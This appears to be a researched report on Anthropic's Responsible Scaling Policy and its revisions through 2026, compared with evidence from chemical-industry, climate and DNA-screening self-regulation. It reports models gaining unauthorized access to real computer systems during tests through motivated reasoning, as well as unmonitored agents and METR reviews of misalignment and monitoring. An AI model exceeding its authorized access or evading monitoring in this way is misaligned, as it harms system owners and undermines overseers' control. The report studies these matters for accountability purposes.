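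Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 is for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. When it introduced the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly blank, because it could not yet tell what much stronger models would need.

Anthropic's policy stated what would trigger it and what would happen then, and it put a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge. This made it more specific than Google's weapons promise or the White House commitments. But Anthropic wrote the tests, ran them and judged the results itself.

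A footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions under certain conditions, and GovAI traced how those conditions widened. In 2023 the footnote required an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions if another developer had passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, which could happen in ordinary competition. If Anthropic did so, it would have to press the US government for regulation.

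### Lapses in the first year

When Anthropic published the second version of the policy, it also disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the first. They appear in the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026).

- It finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of how well models work on their own, without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
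- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- Tests in one field were not designed to leave the safety margin that the policy called for, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale.

The weak tests were the most serious lapse. If a test underestimates a model's capabilities, the company may never learn that the model has crossed a threshold, and the rule has no effect. By Anthropic's own assessment, the risk of a large underestimate was low and all four lapses posed minimal risk.

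A three-day delay hardly matters. Anthropic responded by extending the interval between evaluations to six months, which it said would avoid rushed work. It also updated the policy to acknowledge that it could not yet measure the safety margin with confidence. Both changes brought the policy closer to what Anthropic was already doing. Still, Anthropic disclosed these failures voluntarily, and outsiders could not have found most of them.

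### ASL-3 and the insider exclusion

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, without having established that its models were dangerous enough to require them. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. A later laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended.

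The safeguards against misuse rely on classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Vetted users can get exemptions. ASL-3 also includes security measures to prevent theft of the model's weights.

On May 14, days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers those security measures had to stop. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote.

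According to Karnofsky, people at Anthropic had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required that even a technically skilled employee with authorized access to the weights be unable to steal them, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he believed the company probably met that lower standard even without some of the special measures it had built.

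The change to the footnote mattered because, on the stricter reading, Anthropic would probably not have been ready, and its own rule would have required it to delay the model or invoke the exit clause. Anthropic had reasons to settle the ambiguity, and no outside body had to approve how it did so. It chose the reading it could satisfy just before the stricter one could have forced it to take either step.

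### What the policy changed inside the company

Karnofsky had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, mainly to work on its RSP, and published a long personal account when version 3.0 came out.

He credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards. Researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because the policy required strong protection against jailbreaks. Much of the work lay outside research. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep those systems fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide who should get an exemption. Partners that offered Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same protections.

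These people had different managers and priorities, and not all of them agreed about what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with many departments, and the policy gave them a public goal that the company's leaders supported. Karnofsky calls this a forcing function, meaning that it makes staff finish work they would otherwise have postponed. He is confident that Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something like the RSP. He is less sure that it was worth the effort, since the same people could have worked on other dangers.

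The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work and concentrate on protecting model weights. One measure limited how fast data can leave the company's network, which makes it harder to copy very large files unnoticed. Karnofsky thought this focus was a reasonable bet, but worried that it had drawn attention away from many small, unglamorous improvements that protect against a wider range of attacks.

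#### Pressure on the risk assessments

The higher safety levels had a worse effect. Staff understood them to require protection against government-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the thresholds for those levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready without slowing or pausing development, perhaps for years.

Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds might therefore have halted the company's main business. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments. But he helped manage the process, so his reassurance is weaker evidence than his admission of the pressure, which reflects badly on the company.

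His account suggests a general problem with promises to take a drastic step if a condition is met. The more drastic the step, the more an organization has to gain from deciding that the condition has not been met. An independent judge could reduce this problem, but Anthropic had kept the decision for itself.

According to the policy's log, Anthropic determined on February 10, 2026, that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It acknowledged that this capability was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold for that capability.

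### Version 3.0

The new version took effect on February 24, 2026, the day Amodei met the defense secretary about Anthropic's limits on military use. The timing was probably a coincidence, since Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for a year.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training and release, unless the exit clause applies | No general duty to pause |
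| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | At least ASL-3 protections, whatever rivals do |
| Theft of models by governments | Protection required of Anthropic at higher levels | Protection recommended to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one requiring a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks | One threshold, close to the old higher one, with no such case required |
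| Reporting | Key information about evaluations and releases | A Risk Report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals |
| Outside check | Yearly review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures | The same, plus a review of some Risk Reports |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps part of the promise to delay in an appendix. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and the company has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development as needed to contain the risk. It also promises a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. The policy describes the roadmap's goals, however, as "not hard commitments".

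Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so crossing one did not produce the clear warning that might have persuaded other companies or governments to act. The US government had become less interested in safety rules. Some of the protections implied by the higher levels were beyond any single company, and Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which had concluded that security against the most capable states was not currently possible. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

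Karnofsky thought the race was not a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also thought a company that stopped without clear evidence of danger would look deluded and make later warnings less credible.

### The charge of a broken promise

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the rewrite "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". One such decision is where to work, and Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. If the promise to pause was among those practices, the company benefited from it for more than two years and then withdrew it before keeping it required much sacrifice.

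Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors were less careful. He wrote that a long voluntary pause had never been one of the main goals. He wanted people to judge each change on its merits, because a company that can't correct a badly designed promise may end up doing things that make nobody safer. He also preferred to change the policy early and openly rather than wait until Anthropic needed to invoke the exit clause. Dropping the rule at the last minute would have taught other companies that such promises end as soon as they become inconvenient.

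This answers whether Anthropic was entitled to change the policy. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that people were misled. Karnofsky partly concedes that complaint, accepting that the policy gave the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

GovAI's researchers first reacted negatively, because dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning, and they did not expect a report admitting high risk to get as much attention. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. On balance they thought it better for the company to be honest about this than to keep a promise it would not follow, and they valued the new reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or board approval before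 releasing highly capable models.

The 2023 promise seems to have partly changed Anthropic's practice before the company withdrew it. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic had better defenses against misuse than it would have had without the promise. Anthropic is not known to have paused any model under the rule, and narrowing the security standard in May 2025 helped it avoid a pause.

### How the new version has worked

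#### Goals and revisions

By April 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported meeting two of its roadmap goals. It had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Neither goal was very demanding, because the first required only that projects begin and the second only that staff write a document. Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

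A third, harder goal was to develop an internal method that matched the combined findings of the outsiders Anthropic pays for finding ways to jailbreak its models. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic had only moderate confidence of succeeding by January 1, 2027. Anthropic built an automated system, compared its results with those of the reward programs it ran between April 20 and September 11, and declared the goal complete on October 6. This was a real test with a stated standard, but Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

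The company also added goals in its October roadmap, including a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due on January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

The policy changed four more times between April and July. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 slightly strengthened outside control. It let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors, request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

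That last revision shows how hard it can be to tell whether a rule has become stricter. Version 3.0 covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) widens the threshold by also including weapons that are only as destructive as COVID-19, but narrows it by requiring that the model be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still current on December 2, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page.

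#### Risk Reports

In a Risk Report, Anthropic assesses the dangers of all its public models and some it uses only internally, and explains why it is going ahead. GovAI knew of no other company that did this in a structured way.

Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, rated the risk from models automating research as very low. METR reviewed that section with access to some unpublished material and concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this rating. In May, METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. Outside criticism had therefore led Anthropic to rework its argument, which is not known to have happened under earlier versions of the policy.

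The second report came out in August and ran to 186 pages. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog rud.is, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse.

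These classifiers were the main achievement that Anthropic and Karnofsky claimed for the old policy, and keeping them in place was one of the few promises in version 3.0 that did not depend on competitors. ASL-3 had been in force for only about fifteen months. The gap shows that Anthropic could believe its safeguards were working, and tell the public so, while part of them was missing. It doesn't prove that anyone misused the models, and the company reported it against its own interest.

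Other lapses concerned the company's own use of AI. The section headings in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* list a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources went unmonitored, and a production training run in which a model trained directly on misaligned behavior. Unmonitored agents are the kind of failure that one of Anthropic's roadmap goals is supposed to prevent. The goal is to record all critical development work and search the records for threats from people and AI systems.

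Under version 3.4, such lapses do not necessarily break the policy. Anthropic must either follow the practices it describes in a Risk Report or report noteworthy departures from them. This encourages honesty, but it also makes the promise easier to keep, because the company can comply by admitting that a safeguard failed.

Employees can report suspected violations anonymously, and since early 2026 they have been able to make informal inquiries first. The board receives an update every quarter. If a report turns out to be true and involves a serious safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board but only "may" tell the public. The lack of published violations is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

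#### METR's reviews of the August report

In the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It also argued that they were unlikely to be badly misaligned without anyone knowing, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm if they were. The section includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, but this review has little value as an independent check.

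Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of this argument in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

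METR's review was fairly light. It relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR also helped invent this type of policy, so it is not a complete outsider. But its position gave it more reason to be kind than harsh, which makes its criticism more credible.

The 2023 policy was supposed to ensure that safeguards grew along with capabilities. If the risk was low in mid-2026 mainly because the models could not yet do great harm, keeping it low will depend more on safeguards as the models get stronger.

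### Restraint the policy did not require

In April 2026, Anthropic decided to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software. This was its best-known act of restraint that year, but it fell outside the RSP. Version 3.0 of the policy set no threshold for hacking. GovAI noted that the rewrite had also removed the earlier references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had listed as an ability to keep assessing.

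The danger seems to have been real, though perhaps less dramatic than the announcement implied. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a clear jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an uncertain practical gain in finding them. The restriction ended about two months later, on June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

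Anthropic held back again that summer. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another a few days later. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their usual safeguards against hacking. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

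Anthropic then paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Some teams moved to other work and had to meet security criteria before returning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Only some training stopped, and these details come from the company.

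Anthropic's only known pauses in training came after it withdrew its promise to pause. One explanation is that the earlier models were less dangerous and the safeguards were ready in time. The 2026 pauses also lasted weeks, whereas Karnofsky feared that the old rule might require a pause of years. A company may accept a short pause on its own terms but refuse one that lasts until it solves a hard problem.

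### The research threshold in November 2026

The most revealing test of the new version came when Anthropic decided it had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Under version 3.4, the company crosses that threshold if a model can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation.

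In the policy's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as before and make their methods three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. At double the pace, they would fit two such years into one, and the scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace.

In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned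 toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. METR had better access this time and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, though some of the company's forecasts remained secret.

Anthropic announced its decision in the documents for its stock market listing, which are stronger evidence than a blog post. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later it added that this had happened before. On November 10 it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

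This supports part of Karnofsky's argument. Under the old rule, staff had a strong reason to put off such a declaration. With the penalty gone, Anthropic made it while the evidence was still uncertain. But the declaration also required less of Anthropic than it would have before. The policy now called for more security research, fuller records of AI development, alignment tests and reports open to outside review, and did not require a pause. The old version of nearly the same threshold would have required security that, in Karnofsky's view, Anthropic could not build in time without pausing.

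It is unclear whether the declaration makes an outside review compulsory, because that duty applies when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic declared that its expected rate of progress met the threshold, but the day before, it had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not.

Less than three weeks later, Amodei announced the delay to the company's next training run. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the delay was mainly meant to gain time to secure model weights and improve alignment, two of the concerns behind the old policy's higher levels. Amodei did not present the delay as an RSP requirement, and the company will judge for itself when it is ready to continue.

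In its current policy, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its specific commitments don't cover. Amodei went further in the November essay, writing that if the company stopped believing that AI can be built safely, "we would stop". That promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, whereas the 2023 promise depended on tests and written standards, however imperfect.

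## What studies of many pledging firms found

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a trigger and a responsible officer, which Google's weapons promise lacked. But the two companies faced different customers, rivals and governments, so comparing them can't show how much those features mattered. To isolate a feature's effect, researchers need many organizations that made the same promise, similar ones that did not, and an independent measure of what both groups did. Virus laboratories and AI developers are too few, and disclose too little, for such a study. The best evidence comes from chemical plants, which must report their toxic emissions under American law, and from companies that set targets for their greenhouse gas emissions.

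### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry made its promise after losing the public's trust. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990 only 14% of the public had a favorable opinion of the industry. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a program of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no level of emissions. Each company chose its own goals and graded its own progress, so it could in principle have met the rule on reducing waste by using less office paper. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but one board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s it had never expelled a company for this.

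King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they predicted each factory's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and calculated how far the real figure departed from the prediction:

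relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

Members improved more slowly than non-members. They fell behind by 0.045 a year on this scale, where the standard deviation among firms was about 0.80. The gap is small, but it is the opposite of what the program promised. In a second test, on total emissions, the yearly rate of reduction rose after 1989 by about 11 percentage points for non-members and by less than 2 for members.

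The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. A member that published only its own figures could therefore have credited Responsible Care with a large improvement, and readers could detect the mistake only by comparing members with non-members.

King and Lenox were careful not to claim that the program did harm. When they compared each firm with itself over time, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because this comparison relies on firms that joined or left, and few did. The program may also have led non-members to improve by drawing the attention of activists and regulators to them. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the program achieved.

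AI companies also judge their own compliance with the White House and Seoul commitments, but no public register records what they do in the way the emissions register records what factories emit. Scores based on disclosures, like those for the White House signers, would probably not have shown the gap that King and Lenox found, because a factory that adopted every recommended practice would get full marks even if it kept polluting.

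### Who joins a program

The firms that joined Responsible Care polluted more than others of their size and type, so simply comparing members with non-members can be misleading, a problem economists call self-selection. Suppose that factories with old equipment cut pollution by 2% a year whether or not they join, and factories with new equipment by 6%. If 80 of 100 members have old equipment but only 20 of 100 non-members do, members will cut pollution by 2.8% a year on average and non-members by 5.2%. The program would seem to slow progress even though it had no effect. If mostly firms with new equipment had joined instead, the same program would seem to work.

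In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, an early version of a study published in 2013, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables to separate the effect of Responsible Care from other differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. Instrumental variables here are factors that make a firm more likely to join but don't otherwise affect the plant being studied. In their example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also enroll its Louisiana plant, but the pressure wouldn't directly change the Louisiana plant's emissions. If plants enrolled for such outside reasons become cleaner, the program is probably the cause. The researchers also used firms' membership in the trade association before Responsible Care existed as an instrument.

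The method fails if Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and then introduces it in Louisiana, because the pressure would then reduce pollution in Louisiana even without the program. Statistical tests found no sign of this problem, but they can't rule it out.

The early version covered 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants seemed to emit about 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than comparable plants, but after the correction for the kind of firm that joined, the difference shrank to between 3% and 5% and was no longer statistically significant. The data were consistent with anything from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase in emissions. Most of the apparent harm therefore came from the kind of firm that joined.

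In the published version, which covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms, the corrected estimate was a 15.9% increase in toxicity-weighted pollution, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The estimate depends on the sample and the method, so the exact size of the increase is unreliable, but neither version supports the idea that joining made plants cleaner.

A promise could make conduct worse if it protects the firm from pressure. King and Lenox compared membership to insurance, because a company accused of negligence can point to its participation as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Alphabet's board similarly cited Google's AI Principles as a reason to oppose an independent audit.

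Self-selection is just as serious a problem for pledges on AI and virus research. Most signers of the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons had no such weapons to give up, so their compliance mainly reflects who signed. This objection applies less to the influenza halt of 2012 because the two groups with the most to lose took part.

### Accidents and outside certification

Responsible Care seems to have worked better against accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years, again correcting for self-selection. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching each member's plant with similar plants outside the program instead gave an estimate of 0.66.

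The larger estimate may be too high. The same approach gave a reduction of 5.75 per 100 plants in accidents involving process safety or breaches of the codes, which is more than the reduction in all accidents. The two figures can't both be right for the same set of plants. Still, both methods found a reduction, and even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

The difference between pollution and accidents probably comes from who is harmed. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its workers, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on neighbors. Members of an industry association therefore have good reason to use one another's advice on preventing explosions, even if nobody forces them to. A voluntary code might likewise do more to keep laboratory staff from infecting themselves than to make scientists give up a promising experiment.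 An AI company also has its own reasons to prevent theft of its models, but fewer to delay a profitable release.

The industry responded to its critics by adding third-party checks. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quoted a defender of the program, who said that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes and that a new security program included third-party verification. From 2005, every member had to obtain third-party certification.

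This change let researchers test the effect of third-party certification almost by itself. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the requirement, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no statistically significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

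Outside checks may still be useful despite these results. If a program requires certain procedures but sets no limit on emissions, a certifier can pass a heavily polluting plant. King argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programs combine impartial evaluation with pressure from activist groups or the threat of government regulation. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports test the company's reasoning about danger, not just whether a document exists. But Anthropic's policy does not require it to hold back a model if the reviewers are unconvinced.

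### Expulsion and inspection

A program that never expels anyone may attract the companies that most need to hide bad behavior, which economists call adverse selection. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, attributes part of the problem to shared reputation, because one firm's bad behavior hurts the whole industry. A careless firm can therefore benefit from the good reputation that other firms have built.

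In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, Lenox and Nash (2003) compared members of four trade-association programs with other firms in the same industries. Heavier polluters were more likely to join Responsible Care, which had no real penalties, while a program that expelled violators attracted cleaner firms. This fits the theory that a credible threat of expulsion discourages firms that don't intend to comply from joining. But the study covered only four programs, from industries that differ in many other ways. Nash also observed that trade associations impose environmental codes only where the public thinks an industry lacks self-control or is inherently unsafe, so industries with these programs are not typical of business in general.

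Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul pledge included a way to expel a signer. Mistral could sign in Seoul, publish no safety framework and stay on the list. Expulsion would also hurt an AI company less than it would hurt a chemical firm that relies on its trade association for lobbying and technical advice. A research funder can make a stronger threat, because a laboratory that loses its grants may have to close.

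Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to look for their own violations and report them. These facilities were more likely to follow through and improve their compliance if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

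Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion study, measured pollution itself. Facilities that promised to police themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic substances, and regulators inspected them less. But the improvement appeared only among facilities that already had clean records. There was no evidence that the others polluted less after promising, so it would be a mistake for regulators to relax inspections for every facility that makes the promise.

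The finding about threats is consistent with the case for expulsion because the two concern different stages. A company that makes a promise to escape a penalty has what it wanted once the regulator backs off, but close inspection continues after the promise and makes a breach easier to discover. The result also reflects self-selection, since a company that volunteers without a threat may be more willing to comply. It therefore does not show that removing threats makes reluctant companies honest.

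EcoHealth Alliance, the NIH grantee behind the Wuhan virus experiments, fits the finding about poor records, because it was late in disclosing its first hybrid viruses and late again in reporting a dangerous result. AI companies have faced almost none of the close surveillance that helped in the Clean Air Act study. The European Commission gained the power to examine their models only in August 2026. If that study's finding carries over to AI, using this power should make voluntary safety frameworks more reliable, especially if the Commission examines all the leading competitors.

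### Climate targets that fell due in 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 firms that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They used the reports that companies file with CDP, a nonprofit that collects climate data, and included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a firm's emissions from its own operations or its purchased energy.

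| Outcome by 2021 | Firms | Share | Firms that issued a press release on the outcome | Firms with media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

A target "disappeared" if the firm stopped reporting on it and never disclosed the result. For example, when 2020 came, the airline Finnair did not mention its old target in its financial statements and had set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

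Some firms dropped a target to adopt a more ambitious one, and as a group the firms with vanished targets cut emissions about as much as those that succeeded. But of the vanished targets whose results Jiang and colleagues could work out from published emissions, 63.2% would have been missed. If that share held for all 320, about 200 more firms would count as failures, raising the failure rate from 8.5% to about 28%. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% happened in 2020.

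Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that failed to meet their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. Firms had gained better environmental ratings and more favorable media coverage when they announced the targets. But after the failures, the researchers detected no significant fall in share prices, no worsening of ratings or media sentiment, and no increase in shareholder proposals.

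The three failures that reached the news were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, all of which had admitted them. After articles with the failure in the headline, Kraft Heinz's shares did about 5.8% worse than expected and FedEx's about 4.2% worse. Both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that publicity can lead to a penalty and that firms that admit their failures are the most likely to face it.

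The study shows what happened to the firms' promises. Because it has no comparison group of firms without targets, it doesn't show whether making those promises reduced emissions. Some of the 633 successful firms might have cut emissions just as much without a target.

More recent targets may fare worse. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 58% of the large American companies with targets for direct emissions had flat or rising direct emissions between 2021 and 2025. They may still meet their targets, since many have until 2030 or later. In a poll of sustainability executives, 55% named capital, cost or return on investment as a likely reason to adjust or delay a target. AI companies face the same pressure. Google's electricity demand rose 37% in 2025 as it expanded its AI business, and Amazon's emissions from purchased energy rose 34%, largely because of data centers.

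About seven in ten of the large companies had an outside firm check their figures for direct emissions and purchased energy in 2024. As Tonello points out, these checks show that someone reviewed the data, but not that emissions are falling.

OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research also has a number and a deadline, July 2027. Climate researchers could calculate many of the missing results from published emissions, but OpenAI has not published the figures outsiders would need. If the climate targets are any guide, silence after the deadline would be a bad sign. AI companies may find it harder to quietly drop a safety promise, because METR and the Midas Project track such promises, whereas Jiang and colleagues found no media coverage of the disappearance of the 320 climate targets. AI laboratories seldom promise a quantity, so researchers could not repeat this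 kind of study on them.

### A test purchase from DNA suppliers

In all these studies, researchers relied on records that the companies supplied. Researchers can avoid this reliance by making test purchases. Many companies that make DNA to order have promised, through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, to screen customers and the sequences they request. The aim is to keep the genetic material of dangerous pathogens from people who might misuse it.

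Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024), in *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening*, tested this screening in coordination with the FBI. They ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Effective screening should have caught the orders, but 36 suppliers shipped the fragments. A fragment cannot infect anyone, but the result was far worse than the industry's assurances had implied.

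Industry representatives replied that the buyer was a genuine biosecurity organization, so a supplier that checked the customer would have had good grounds to ship. This is a reasonable defense of a supplier that recognized the sequence, looked into the buyer and approved the sale, but not of one that never recognized the sequence, and the count of 36 doesn't separate the two. The test also wasn't a controlled comparison of suppliers that had promised to screen with those that had not. But only two of the 38 suppliers refused, so the promise can't have made a large difference in this test unless very few of them had made it.

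Outsiders can test an AI company's public models in much the same way, by requesting help that the company has promised to refuse. Anthropic pays people to do this. The industry's defense would be weaker here, because a public chatbot usually has little information about who is asking. Outsiders need an organization's permission to examine models it uses only internally or experiments inside its laboratory, so the organization knows when it is being tested.
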